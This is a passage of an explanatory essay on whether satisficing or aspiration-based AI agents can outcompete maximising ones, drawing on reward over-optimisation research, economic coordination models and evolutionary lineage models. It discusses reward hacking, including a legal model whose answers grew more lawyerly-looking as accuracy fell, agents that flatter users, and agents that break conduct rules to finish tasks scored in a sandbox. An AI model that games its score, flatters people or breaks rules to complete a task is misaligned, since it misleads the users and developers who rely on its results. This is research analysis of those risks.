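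Theory conflicts with some of the evidence on whether over-optimising an imperfect measure is a worse problem in more capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable agent that maximises a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes does worse than one that acts at random. An incompetent agent running a power grid would struggle to get its code accepted, but a highly competent one could rearrange the grid to suit the measure. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. However, Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise noticeably more. Those models were far weaker than the agents in the theory, so both results could be right. The theory is as much a reason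 to use a weaker maximiser as to use a non-maximising agent.

### When stopping early costs the user

For many tasks the objective is accurate and anyone can check the result. When a butler buys tea, for example, the price is a real objective rather than a proxy for one. A butler that accepts the first plan under a dollar and spends 90 cents, when a 30-cent plan would have made the same tea, wastes 60 cents of its household's money. Khalaf and colleagues note that if a system could optimise the true value directly, that value would keep rising.

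The objective doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. In Wahi's example, a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. Well-behaved noise only makes the improvement smaller than it looks. In all these cases the satisficing agent gives its user less than a maximising agent would, unless the user had no use for more.

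The theory of Aouad and colleagues contains a stronger argument for maximising. Suppose each answer's score is its expected true value, given all the feedback collected so far. The true value of the chosen answer then equals its score on average, so raising the score cannot lower the average true value. The curve levels off instead of falling. On this view, over-optimisation comes from a fault in the score, which a competitor can fix without giving up maximisation.

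Developers are working on ways to reduce over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less. Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus among researchers that developers should limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. In Gao's experiments, a penalty on this distance had much the same effect as stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues write that most known examples of systems exploiting their scores are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective.

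The maximising agent may already stop optimising near the point where true value peaks, so its payoff could be almost equal to the non-maximising agent's. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the right stopping point for best-of-n, but it needs a sample of true values as well as scores. A developer with that sample could also use it to improve a maximiser's objective.

A non-maximising agent has a clearer advantage when nobody knows how the score is wrong but somebody knows roughly how much is enough. A household can ask for 100 to 150 ml of tea without knowing how two litres would be scored. But it probably couldn't say how persuasive a legal argument should be, so it would know no more about where to set the range than about how to correct the score.

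### Can the agent hit its target?

A restrained agent also has to reach the level it aims for. The aspiration-based agent of Dima and colleagues reaches its level on average, provided it knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. An intern working under Heitzig tried to build agents that learn to reach theirs by trial and error.

The starting point was Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total future reward, Q, that follows each action. An ordinary Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The simplest aspiration-based version mixes actions so that the average Q lies a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, so it maximises when λ = 1.

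This worked in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, because rewards rose in proportion to λ. Rewards were no longer proportional to λ in tasks where one choice affects the next. In one two-step example, the highest possible total is 20 but the agent collects 20λ² on average, so setting λ to one half yields an average of 5, not the 10 a user might expect.

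A second version started from the total the user wants and adjusted the remaining target after every step. Simply subtracting each reward from the target can fail, because the agent can't give back a reward that was too large. If an agent with a target of 10 receives 15 on its first move half the time and gets exactly 10 the other half, its average is 12.5.

To fix this, the intern rescaled the target to lie between the lowest and highest totals the agent could still reach. Rescaling requires accurate estimates of both totals, whereas a maximiser only has to rank the best action first. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent tended to choose the maximising actions whatever its target. After a million training steps, with the upper and lower limits trained separately, rescaling caught up with simple subtraction in a bandit problem and a boat race, but the agent still performed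 poorly at crossing an empty grid.

These early experiments measured how far the agents missed their targets, not whether a user with a faulty score would have been better off. They still suggest that aspiration-based agents have a practical disadvantage, because an agent that aims for a range needs good estimates to serve its user well, while a maximiser can do so with rough ones.

### Satisficing algorithms against maximising ones

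Satisficing agents, which treat the target as a minimum, have done better. Researchers in Japan have developed a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), which gives each option i the value

ρ_i(r_i − S),

where ρ_i is the option's share of all trials so far, r_i is its average reward and S is the level that counts as good enough. The agent takes the option with the highest value.

Suppose a butler has several tea recipes and S is 0.8. Recipe A has averaged 0.90 over 60% of all cups, and recipe B has averaged 0.95 over 10%. Their values are 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, so the butler sticks with A. If S were 1, no recipe would be good enough. The values would be −0.06 and −0.005, and the butler would try B. The rule favours familiar recipes when results are good enough and less familiar ones when they are not.

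If the averages are accurate, staying with A loses 0.05 points a cup compared with B, or 5 points over a hundred cups. Theorists call this cumulative loss "regret". A household that minds only cups below 0.8 would not count any of it as a loss.

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) proves that RS always finds an option above the level S if one exists. It also proves that, if S is set optimally, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. By contrast, the regret of standard maximising algorithms for bandit problems keeps growing, though ever more slowly. However, an optimal S lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best options, so that only the best option is good enough. The agent then finds the best option by satisficing, but whoever sets S must already know a good deal about the options' rewards.

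In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) tested the effect of a wrong level in 1,000 simulations with eight options whose chances of reward were random. With an optimal level, RS had less regret than SAT-UCB⁺, another satisficing algorithm. With a level of 1.0, which no option could reach, RS never settled on an option and its regret grew at a constant rate. A version that lowered the level in response to evidence largely avoided this. They plotted Thompson sampling, a strong maximising algorithm, as a baseline, but the advantage they report is over SAT-UCB⁺.

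*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) directly compares a non-maximising agent with maximisers. The non-maximising agent combined a version of RS with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. Its competitors were an ordinary DQN and one that received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, with a target of 195. The other was to find the single rewarded end point among 49 in a branching maze.

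Averaged over 100 simulations, the satisficing agent balanced the pole for longer than both competitors and improved faster in the early rounds. In the maze, its lead was clearest when the reward was hard to reach. It got to an average return of 0.8 by round 100,000, while the DQN with the bonus took about 200,000 rounds.

The satisficing agent therefore served its user at least as well as the maximisers did. But its target on the pole task was 97.5% of the maximum, and once it met that target, it stopped experimenting and kept taking the action with the highest estimated value. The rewards were also accurate, so the experiment supports satisficing as a way to learn but did not test over-optimisation.

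Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, designed simple grid worlds that come closer to showing that restraint helps. In one, an agent loses points for eating too little or too much, and they expect that "trivial maximizing agents will fail". They provide scores only for random agents and agents with handwritten rules, so this remains a prediction. It also applies only to a maximiser that ignores the penalty for overeating, since one that included the penalty in its objective would stop eating in time.

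None of these tests combines a target-seeking agent, a maximising competitor and a faulty score. A test with all three would show most directly whether restraint improves the user's payoff.

### Which result does the user see?

Users copy one another based on what they can see, so they may choose the maximiser even if the restrained agent has the higher true value. With the values in the table, an agent that stops at d = 5 has a true value of 2.5 and a score of 5, while one that continues to d = 9 has a true value of 0.9 and a score of 9. Users who see true values therefore prefer the restrained agent, but those who see only scores prefer the maximiser.

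When a user of the maximising agent meets a user of the restrained agent, either may switch to the other's agent under the Fermi rule, with a selection intensity of 1. If users see true values, the user of the maximising agent switches with a probability of 0.83. If they see only scores, the user of the restrained agent switches with a probability of 0.98. Each agent behaves the same way in both cases, but in a large population the restrained agent takes over when users see true values and dies out when they see only scores.

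Most users see something of both an agent's true value and its score. Suppose they judge the agent by a weighted average, with weight w on the true value and 1 − w on the score. The restrained agent then appears to be worth 5 − 2.5w and the maximiser 9 − 8.1w, so the restrained agent appears better only if w is greater than about 0.71. That threshold depends on the illustrative coefficients, but it shows that users who notice the real result half the time may still choose the worse agent.

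A household tastes every cup of tea, so its w is close to 1, and it will soon replace a butler that adds six spoonfuls of sugar. Legal advice is harder to judge. As the model in *Better Call Reward* lost accuracy, its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. An index of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum. A client who couldn't check the law would have thought the model was improving and told the neighbours so. The same may happen with agents that flatter their users, since people can enjoy the flattery long before they discover that the advice was bad.

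Users' ability to see the real result can also change while the agents stay the same. With the numbers above, the maximiser wins if w is 0.6 and the restrained agent wins if w is 0.8. A consumer organisation could raise w from 0.6 to 0.8 by testing agents on real outcomes and publishing the results.

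## Can a simple rule drive out a maximising one when maximising is costly?

A maximising agent with an accurate objective can still lose users if searching for the best action costs them more than they gain from it. Economists have long argued about a similar question for firms. Milton Friedman conjectured in 1953 that markets drive out firms that don't behave as if they maximised profit. Schipper (2005) set out to prove the conjecture in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* but found a model in which it is false.

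*Endogenous selection of aspiring and rational rules in coordination games* (Dziubiński and Roy, 2007) presents the economic model closest to a contest between agents. Its players choose between a maximising rule and a satisficing one by looking at how well each has recently performed, much as users might choose between two agents. The model is about players of a game, not AI, and the butlers below are only an illustration of it.

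### Two shops

Every day, the town's butlers pair up at random to place a bulk order for tea. Each butler picks a shop without knowing where its partner will go. Each household saves $3 if both butlers go to the wholesaler and $2 if both go to the corner shop. If they go to different shops, they can't place the order and neither household saves anything.

Dziubiński and Roy call the two payoffs σ and δ and require only that 0 < δ < σ. Here σ = 3 and δ = 2. This is a coordination game because the right shop for a butler depends on where the others go.

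The maximising butler follows what Dziubiński and Roy call the rational rule. It finds out how many butlers use each shop, works out the expected saving at each and goes where the saving is higher. It looks only one day ahead. This research costs its household c a day, where c can be tiny but must be more than zero and less than δ. In this example c is ten cents. When the better shop depends on what the other maximising butlers do, Dziubiński and Roy assume that all the maximising butlers choose the shop that is better for them as a group, which favours the maximising rule.

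The satisficing butler follows the "aspiring rule". It does no research. Its aspiration level α is the same for all such butlers and never changes. If its last trip saved at least α, it goes back to the same shop. Otherwise it may try the other shop, and the larger the shortfall, the sooner it does so. Despite its name, the rule is satisficing rather than aspiration-based, because it has no upper limit.

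### How the shares change

Let x be the share of households with a satisficing butler, and y the share of satisficing butlers that use the wholesaler. Let m be the share of maximising butlers that use the wholesaler, which is either 1 or 0 except during a brief changeover. The share of all butlers that use the wholesaler is then q = xy + (1 − x)m.

Households switch towards the type of butler with the higher average payoff:

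dx/dt = κ₁[(1 − x)·g(π_S − π_M) − x·g(π_M − π_S)].

Here π_S and π_M are the average payoffs from satisficing and maximising butlers, with the research cost subtracted from π_M. The function g is zero for negative numbers and increases for positive ones, so households move in only one direction at a time. The constant κ₁ sets how fast they move.

Unlike users who follow the Fermi rule, these households never switch to the type that is doing worse. They also don't need to meet anyone who owns the other type, because everyone can see the difference in averages. A type of butler that has disappeared can therefore return if it would do better.

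Satisficing butlers change shops according to

dy/dt = κ₂[f(α)(1 − y)q − f(α)·y(1 − q) + f(α − δ)(1 − y)(1 − q)],

where f has the same general shape as g. The term with (1 − y)q covers satisficing butlers that went to the corner shop while their partners went to the wholesaler. They saved nothing, so they fell short by the whole of α and tend to move to the wholesaler. The term with y(1 − q) covers the opposite mismatch, which sends butlers to the corner shop. The last term covers butlers that met their partners at the corner shop and saved δ. They try the wholesaler only if α is greater than δ. Butlers that meet at the wholesaler stay there, since Dziubiński and Roy assume that α is at most σ.

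The two mismatch terms add up to f(α)(1 − x)(m − y). When two satisficing butlers miss each other, both are equally likely to move, so nothing changes on average, but when a satisficing butler misses a maximising one, only the satisficing butler reacts. Mismatches therefore pull satisficing butlers towards whichever shop the maximising ones use.

### What is the research worth?

A maximising butler always goes to the better shop, while some satisficing butlers may be at the worse one. Its advantage is

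(difference between the shops) × (share of satisficing butlers at the worse shop) − c.

The table applies this to a town in which almost every household has a satisficing butler.

| Satisficing butlers at the wholesaler | Expected saving at the wholesaler | Expected saving at the corner shop | Average for satisficing butlers | Maximising butler, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.90 |
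| 20% | $0.60 | $1.60 | $1.40 | $1.50 |
| 40% | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.10 |
| 70% | $2.10 | $0.60 | $1.65 | $2.00 |
| 100% | $3.00 | $0.00 | $3.00 | $2.90 |

Research is worth its cost when butlers are split between the shops and one shop is clearly better, as in the rows for 20% and 70%. At 40% the shops are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one a butler picks. Once every butler uses the wholesaler, the maximising butler spends ten cents a day on research and still goes to the same shop as the satisficing butler, so its household saves $2.90 while the neighbours save $3.

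### How the maximising rule dies out

If the aspiration level is above δ, say 2.5, satisficing butlers keep looking for something better than the corner shop. Dziubiński and Roy prove that in this case, if more than δ/(δ + σ) of them (40% here) start at the wholesaler, the population ends up with only satisficing butlers, all at the wholesaler. This holds for any cost of maximising between zero and δ.

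Satisficing butlers may do badly at first. If half the households have one, and these butlers are split evenly between the two shops, they save $1.38 on average, while maximising butlers save $2.15 after costs. Households start to switch to maximising butlers. But all the maximising butlers use the wholesaler, so satisficing butlers at the corner shop often miss their partners and move to the wholesaler too. Once about 97% of them are there, their remaining mistakes cost less than ten cents a day on average, and households begin to switch back.

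With the switching functions from Dziubiński and Roy's simulations, scaled to this game, the satisficing share falls from 50% to about 36% within about six units of time. It then takes more than 500 units to climb to 90%. The recovery is slower because households respond roughly in proportion to the square of the payoff difference. That difference reaches 78 cents early on but never exceeds about ten cents later. Anyone who compared the two butlers during the early phase would conclude that maximising was winning. If research cost one cent instead of ten, the final stage would take about a hundred times as long.

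The model also has infinitely many players, so a share can become very small without reaching zero. In a small town, the satisficing butler might lose its last household before its performance caught up.

### When both rules survive

The outcome can differ if most satisficing butlers start at the corner shop and their aspiration level is only just above δ. The maximising butlers then use the corner shop too, because their partners are there. Satisficing butlers that save $2 fall slightly short of their aspiration level, so occasionally one tries the wholesaler, usually finds no partner there and saves nothing.

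For α = 2.15 and switching rates that grow with the square of the shortfall, the two equations balance when about 92.5% of households have satisficing butlers and 7.5% have maximising ones. About 6% of the satisficing butlers are at the wholesaler on any given day. Both types save their households about $1.79. That is less than everyone would save by staying at the corner shop, and far less than the $3 available at the wholesaler.

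This balance is stable. If more households adopt maximising butlers, a satisficing butler that tries the wholesaler is more likely to have a partner that won't follow it there, so it gives up sooner. Satisficing butlers then make fewer mistakes, and research is no longer worth ten cents. If maximising butlers become rarer, these mistakes become more common and research is worth ten cents again. Satisficing butlers keep changing shops, but equal numbers move in each direction.

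Without any maximising butlers, nothing would make the satisficing ones leave the wholesaler, and in time they would all end up there. So in this outcome, the maximising rule survives because of mistakes that last longer when maximising butlers are present.

Dziubiński and Roy prove that for every aspiration level close enough above δ, there is some cost at which a stable mixture like this exists. They don't work out the exact conditions, so such a mixture may also exist at higher aspiration levels. In a simulation with σ = 5, δ = 2, α = 2.15 and a cost of 0.1, most populations that started with the maximising players on the worse action moved towards the mixture. With an aspiration level of 2.7 and a cost of 1, there was no such mixture, and the simulated populations moved to the better action with no maximising players left.

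### Low aspirations

If the aspiration level is at or below δ, a satisficing butler that saves $2 has no reason to try anything else. The last term of the second equation disappears, so satisficing butlers learn only from their mismatches with maximising ones. They gradually come to use the same shop, and the maximising butler then offers no benefit to offset its cost.

Dziubiński and Roy write in their introduction that the maximising rule then dies out from any starting point, but their proofs are a little weaker. The proofs cover every population that starts with more than δ/(δ + σ) of its satisficing players on the better action. If the maximising players start on the worse action, the proofs cover only populations in which they stay on it. Dziubiński and Roy could not rule out that other populations cycle, although in one simulated scenario nearly all populations whose maximising players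 started on the worse action lost those players.

The satisficing butler can win without benefiting the town. If research costs ten cents and more than about 44% of the satisficing butlers start at the wholesaler, at least 96% of them end up there. If nearly everyone starts at the corner shop, they stay there, and each household's saving remains at $2. A higher research cost can make matters worse. In simulations with a cost of 0.8 instead of 0.12, some populations lost their maximising players before many of the others had learned to choose the better action.

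The level of aspiration therefore matters a great deal, and Dziubiński and Roy keep it fixed. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, let aspiration levels compete with one another, without any maximising players. When payoffs contain ordinary random noise, players with lower aspirations do better, because they are less likely to abandon a good action after a bad day. Aspirations then keep falling. (This need not happen if extreme luck is common.)

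In Binmore and Samuelson's model, however, players who have learned to expect little choose the "risk-dominant" action in the very long run. This is the action that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either one. Here it is going to the wholesaler, which would save $1.50 on average, compared with $1 at the corner shop. Competition between aspiration levels therefore does not clearly threaten the better outcome in this game, though reaching it may take an extremely long time.

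### When the best action needs no research

Dziubiński and Roy limit their result in a footnote. In some games, one action is best whatever the other player does, such as defecting in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A maximising player then needs no information about others, so Dziubiński and Roy set the cost of maximising at zero. The maximiser's average payoff can't fall below that of players who use any other rule, and maximising always survives.

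Maximising doesn't necessarily take over. If satisficing players also learn to defect, both groups earn the same and nobody has a reason to switch. But satisficing players who sometimes cooperate will lose ground. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) studied a large population in which everyone had the same aspiration level, which adjusted to roughly the average payoff. If players reacted strongly enough to disappointment, a constant share of them, always less than half, went on cooperating. Nobody in that population was maximising. A newcomer who always defected would have earned more than the average player, so the cooperation would have been vulnerable to a maximising competitor.

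The footnote assumes that defecting today doesn't affect how others treat the defector tomorrow. *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (Posch, 2001) drops that assumption. Its players meet a new opponent each round and see what that opponent earned in the previous round. If the opponent earned more, they change their own action. Posch mixed them with players who always defect, as a maximiser who thinks only about the current round would.

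Suppose each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5. When defectors are rare, they mostly meet cooperators. After a defector gets 1.5, its next opponent sees that it did better and switches to defection, so the defector gets 0. The new opponent in the round after that cooperates again. The defector therefore averages 0.75, while the others get about 1. Rare defectors do worse whenever the payoff from exploiting a cooperator is less than twice the payoff from mutual cooperation. If players compare themselves with a random third person instead of their opponent, they all end up defecting.

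### Changing conditions

The satisficing butler can do without research in the two-shop game because nothing changes once everyone has settled on a shop. If shops sometimes closed unexpectedly, a maximising butler would learn of it in advance through its research, while a satisficing one would waste several trips. If each closure cost the satisficing household $5 in lost savings, research at ten cents a day would pay for itself if closures came more often than once every fifty days.

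*Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure* (Sethi and Franke, 1995) models producers whose output decisions depend on one another. Some producers paid to predict outcomes correctly, while others used a free rule that adapts to past experience. Evolution favoured the producers who paid if optimising was cheap or the environment varied a lot, but those using the free rule generally persisted.

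As in Dziubiński and Roy's two-shop game, players in their later paper, *Popularity of reinforcement-based and belief-based learning models* (2012), choose between a best-response rule that needs a costly prediction and a free rule based on past payoffs. The paper reports conditions under which either rule takes over completely and others under which both survive, so a positive cost does not always make maximising disappear.

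Maximisers can also lose when maximising is free, as Schipper's model shows. In the model, a few firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Optimising firms choose the most profitable output given what their rivals last produced. Imitating firms copy the output of whichever firm made the largest profit. In the long run, the imitators earn more than the optimisers.

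Suppose two firms, an optimiser and an imitator, have no production costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the imitator produces 6 units, the optimiser's best response is 3. The price is then 3, so the imitator earns 18 and the optimiser 9. The imitator copies the more profitable firm, which is itself, so it keeps producing 6. The optimiser earns less because it holds down its output in response to a rival that doesn't adjust. If both firms had optimised, each would have produced 4 units and earned 16.

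The firms in Schipper's model cannot change their decision rule, so he infers from their profits that imitators would drive optimisers out. The effect also requires firms large enough to move the price. It could matter for a few trading agents that dominate a market, but not for a butler that buys tea for one household, because its purchases are too small to affect the price.

### Would AI users bear the cost?

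An AI agent's equivalent of the daily research cost is what it spends on information and calculation that a satisficing agent does without. Best-of-n sampling illustrates how fast this cost can grow. On the illustrative curve based on the formula of Gao and colleagues, the true value of an answer rises from 0.9 to 1.6 to 2.1 as the amount of optimisation d increases from 1 to 2 to 3. Reaching those levels takes about 6, 150 and 22,000 candidate answers. If each candidate cost the user 0.001, the net payoffs would be about 0.89, 1.45 and −20, so a user would be much worse off with an agent that went on to d = 3, despite getting a better answer.

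A maximiser that counts its own computing costs would stop near d = 2, where the net payoff is highest. That would remove most of its disadvantage, but it would still need some computing to estimate what further search is worth.

Costs only influence the users who pay them. Dziubiński and Roy subtract the cost from the player's own payoff, and everyone compares payoffs after this deduction. But suppose both butlers have the same fixed monthly fee, and the manufacturer pays for the research. Both households now see a saving of $3 at the wholesaler. The research costs users nothing extra, so the maximising butler can never fall behind, and it does better whenever satisficing butlers are split between the shops. The manufacturer could keep this up for as long as it was willing to lose money on research. If it charged by use instead, households would notice the ten cents.

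It is harder for a manufacturer to shield users from delay than from the cost of the search. A butler that spends ten minutes ringing round before it goes out delivers the tea ten minutes later, even if the manufacturer pays for the calls. The delay matters little if the agent works overnight, but it may decide which agent people use when they are waiting for an answer.

A manufacturer can also do the research once and share it among many users, or do most of the calculation during training. Suppose this cut the cost to a hundredth of a cent per household per day. The satisficing butler would still win from the same starting points in Dziubiński and Roy's infinite population. But in a town of a thousand households that copied one another by the Fermi rule, with payoffs in dollars and a selection intensity of 1, its probability of winning from an equal split would be only 0.51.

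Not every non-maximising agent is cheaper to run than a maximising one. The satisficing butler in the two-shop game only has to remember its last trip, but the aspiration-based agent of Dima and colleagues recalculates its reachable range at every step, which can take as much calculation as finding the best action. If it costs its user as much as a maximising butler does, it has no cost advantage.

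## Can maximising agents lose because they all choose alike?

A maximising agent with an accurate objective and as much computation as it needs can still lose users, because copies of it that face the same situation make the same choice. If that choice turns out badly, all their users are affected at once. If an option gets worse as more people use it, agents that all pick the best one can end up worse off than agents that settled for something else. Most models of these two effects, shared risk and crowding, describe animals, firms or investors, but a few recent ones describe AI.

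### One bad month

Suppose the butlers in a growing town buy tea each month from one of two importers. In 70% of months the northern importer's tea is good and the southern importer's is mouldy. In the other 30% it is the other way round, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of month it will be. A household that gets good tea persuades one newcomer to adopt the same type of butler. A household that gets mouldy tea gives up its butler permanently.

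A butler that maximises the chance of good tea always buys from the northern importer. Its number of users multiplies by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 a month on average, and no other policy has a higher average. But the first bad month leaves it with no users, and its chance of surviving ten months is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The average after ten months is still 29 times the starting number, because a butler that survives has 1,024 times as many users as it started with.

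A non-maximising butler might instead choose at random, going north 70% of the time. When the northern tea is good, 70% of its households are happy and its users multiply by 1.4. When the northern tea is mouldy, 30% are happy and its users multiply by 0.6. The average monthly multiplier is only 1.16. But over ten months, seven good and three bad, its users multiply by 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3, which is growth of 8.6% a month.

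Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, work out the general case. Individuals in their model choose once between two actions, leave a number of offspring that depends on the choice and on chance, and die. The offspring choose in the same way as their parents. Everyone who takes the same action in the same generation has the same number of offspring, so luck is common to all of them. If a share f of a type takes action A, and the two actions yield x_A and x_B offspring, the type's long-run growth rate is

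μ(f) = E[log(f·x_A + (1 − f)·x_B)].

The formula uses a logarithm because a type's size after many rounds is the product of its growth factors. A single zero makes the whole product zero. For the tea importers, the formula becomes log 2 + 0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.7.

| Share of a type's butlers that go north | Average growth per month | Long-run growth per month |
|---|---|---|
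| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 16% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 24% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 32% | −6.9% |
| 100% | 40% | extinct after the first bad month |

The type that goes north 90% of the time never dies out in a single month, but it shrinks in the long run, even though its average growth is twice that of the 70% type.

Choosing each option as often as it succeeds is called probability matching. People do something similar when they guess the tosses of a biased coin, although they would win more often by always naming the more likely side. Brennan and Lo suggest that the habit evolved because of shared risk.

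### How bad does the bad month have to be?

The result holds only if failures drive away enough users. Brennan and Lo show that always choosing A grows fastest if the expected ratio of B's offspring to A's is below 1. Suppose a fraction c of households keep their butlers after mouldy tea. The ratio is then 0.7(c/2) + 0.3(2/c), which is below 1 if c is greater than 6/7. So the butler that always goes north grows fastest if fewer than one in seven of the affected households leave after a bad month.

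If half of them leave, the best mixture is 83% north and 17% south. In the long run, the mixed type then grows by 36% a month and the maximising type by 32%. The maximising butler keeps gaining users in a growing town, but the ratio of its users to the mixed type's halves in about two years.

The failures must also hit everyone at the same time. If each household's crate went mouldy independently, then each month about 70% of a maximising butler's many users would get good tea, and their number would grow by a steady 40%. Brennan and Lo find that the choice that is best for the individual is then also best for the type. *An evolutionary model of bounded rationality and intelligence* adds that when intelligence has a cost, probability matching can occur even with independent risks, depending on the cost.

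### Everyone on the same ferry

Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, reaches a similar conclusion in a setting without growth. He illustrates it with a choice between two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. All the rational passengers board the well-maintained ferry, while error-prone passengers end up on both. If the well-maintained ferry sinks, no rational passenger survives, but some of the others do.

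In Kuhle's model, entrepreneurs repeatedly choose between two technologies, and the market eliminates those who pick the one that fails. Types of entrepreneur differ in how often they pick the technology that is more likely to succeed. The types that always or never pick it die out with probability 1, while every type in between persists. Unlike the maximising players in the two-shop game, Kuhle's rational entrepreneurs pay nothing for being rational.

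His second example is a capital market. Investors who minimise their risk of ruin all hold the same fully diversified portfolio, so one severe crash closes all their funds. Investors who put everything into one randomly chosen asset fail more often, but in every crash a few of them hold an asset that did well.

An individual entrepreneur gains little from belonging to a type that survives. If the better technology succeeds 70% of the time, an entrepreneur who always picks it has a 2.8% chance of lasting ten rounds, compared with 0.4% for one who picks it 70% of the time. Kuhle's mixed types persist only because his population is infinite. After seven good rounds and three bad ones, about 0.2% of the 70% type would remain. Since nobody replaces those who leave, any finite population would eventually lose every type.

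### Lineages of AI agents

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to AI. Many copies of one agent (a lineage) must each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document that it perhaps ought to withhold. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Only the copies that took that action produce new copies.

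Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A copy that always does the task earns a reward 80% of the time, but its whole lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, which comes after five generations on average. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of the copies do the task and 20% observe the rule, although each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time. If part of the risk is independent between copies, the best share of copies doing the task is higher. It is 88% when all the copies share one outcome in half of the generations and each has its own in the other half.

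The result reverses in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer rewards only finished tasks. The lineage that always does the task grows fastest there. A developer who chose agents by their sandbox results would therefore pick the lineage that dies out first once conduct matters.

Brennan and colleagues also compare two ways of balancing the objectives. One gives each objective a fixed weight, and the agent becomes more likely to choose the action with the higher weighted score. If the task has any weight at all, a valuable enough task makes the agent break a rule almost every time, even where people never reward it for doing so. The other method counts. If a situation has arisen n times and the environment rewarded the task k times, the agent does the task with probability

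(α + k)/(α + β + n),

where α and β represent its initial leaning. With α = β = 1, an agent that has seen 80 task rewards in 100 cases does the task 79% of the time.

In a simulation with 144 situations, the best fixed weights slowed a lineage's growth so much that after 100 generations it would be less than a thousandth of the size of an ideal one. A lineage losing growth at the rate the counting agent had reached after 20,000 generations of learning would be about 60% of the ideal size after the same 100 generations. A counting agent can also unlearn. After 100 cases in which people rewarded only conduct, the agent needs 100 sandbox cases before it does the task half the time, but after 12 sandbox cases it is already more likely than not to have committed a first violation.

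Forbidding an action avoids violations but is risky if the designer has misjudged what people want. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, the lineage dies out after 20 cases on average.

In the paper's clearest test of a maximiser, Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks with REINFORCE, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely and so pushes up each copy's own expected reward. These networks moved towards always taking whichever action the environment rewarded more often. After 20,000 generations, a lineage that followed them would have grown each generation by roughly a third of the ideal factor or less, and the gap was still widening. Another network, which learned to predict which action would earn the reward and kept retraining on its whole history, came very close to the ideal. These figures are calculated growth rates, and the networks did not compete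 for users.

### Do users multiply?

Copying among users need not work like reproduction. Suppose the town has stopped growing and nobody gives up their butler for good. Households instead compare their latest pots of tea, with a payoff of 1 for good tea and 0 for mouldy, and copy one another by the Fermi rule. Let x be the share of households with the randomising butler. If each household reconsiders once a month on average, the logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes by

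- −0.3 · tanh(β/2) in a month when the northern tea is good, because 30% of randomising butlers went south;
- +0.3 · tanh(β/2) in a month when it is mouldy, because that 30% now has the only good tea.

Good months for the maximising butler are more than twice as common as bad ones, so it wins in the long run whatever the selection intensity. At β = 1, the randomising butler typically falls from half of all households to about 6% in 50 months. The outcome here depends on the average payoff, because in a bad month the maximising butler loses only those users who meet a happier neighbour and copy them.

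The growth argument therefore applies where success creates new copies and failure removes old ones. Brennan and colleagues give the examples of a training process that carries rewarded copies into the next round, and a customer who gives the next job to whichever copy completed the last one. A product would nearly meet this condition if it spread by recommendation and its disappointed users never returned.

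Even then, mixing protects a type only if one copy's failures don't count against the others. Suppose a regulator withdraws a whole product as soon as any household reports mouldy tea. Some copies of the randomising butler use the wrong importer every month, so the regulator withdraws it in the first month. The maximising butler lasts until the first bad month, a little over three months on average.

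Users also have little reason to choose the randomising butler. It brings a household good tea 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the maximising one. Diversification benefits the butler's manufacturer, whose product stays on the market, but the household gets good tea less often.

A manufacturer that understood this could build a maximiser with a different objective. An agent that maximised μ(f) would also send 70% of its copies north, and Brennan and colleagues note that both the mixed and the uniform behaviour result from optimisation. The type that maximises the expected payoff of a single round dies out. Manufacturers could also sell several maximising butlers that make different forecasts, or rely on users to give their agents different objectives.

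Non-maximising agents don't all diversify either. Satisficing butlers that pick the first good-enough importer from the same alphabetical list will all pick the same one. A quantilizer chooses at random, but how widely its choices spread depends on its settings. If its base distribution is split evenly between the two importers, it always chooses the northern one when it draws from the top 50%, and chooses it 70% of the time when it draws from the top 71%.

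### When the best option fills up

Crowding can help a non-maximising agent even when users only copy one another and no failure removes anyone. Suppose all the maximising butlers go to the cheapest tea shop in town, where the queue grows with their number. The satisficing butlers take the first acceptable shop they pass. If m is the share of households with a maximising butler, let the payoffs be

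π_M = 1.0 − 0.2m and π_S = 0.9.

When maximising butlers are rare, they do better than non-maximising ones and gain users. Once they serve more than half the town, the wait in the queue outweighs the saving on tea, and users switch back. The two types therefore coexist, each serving half the town.

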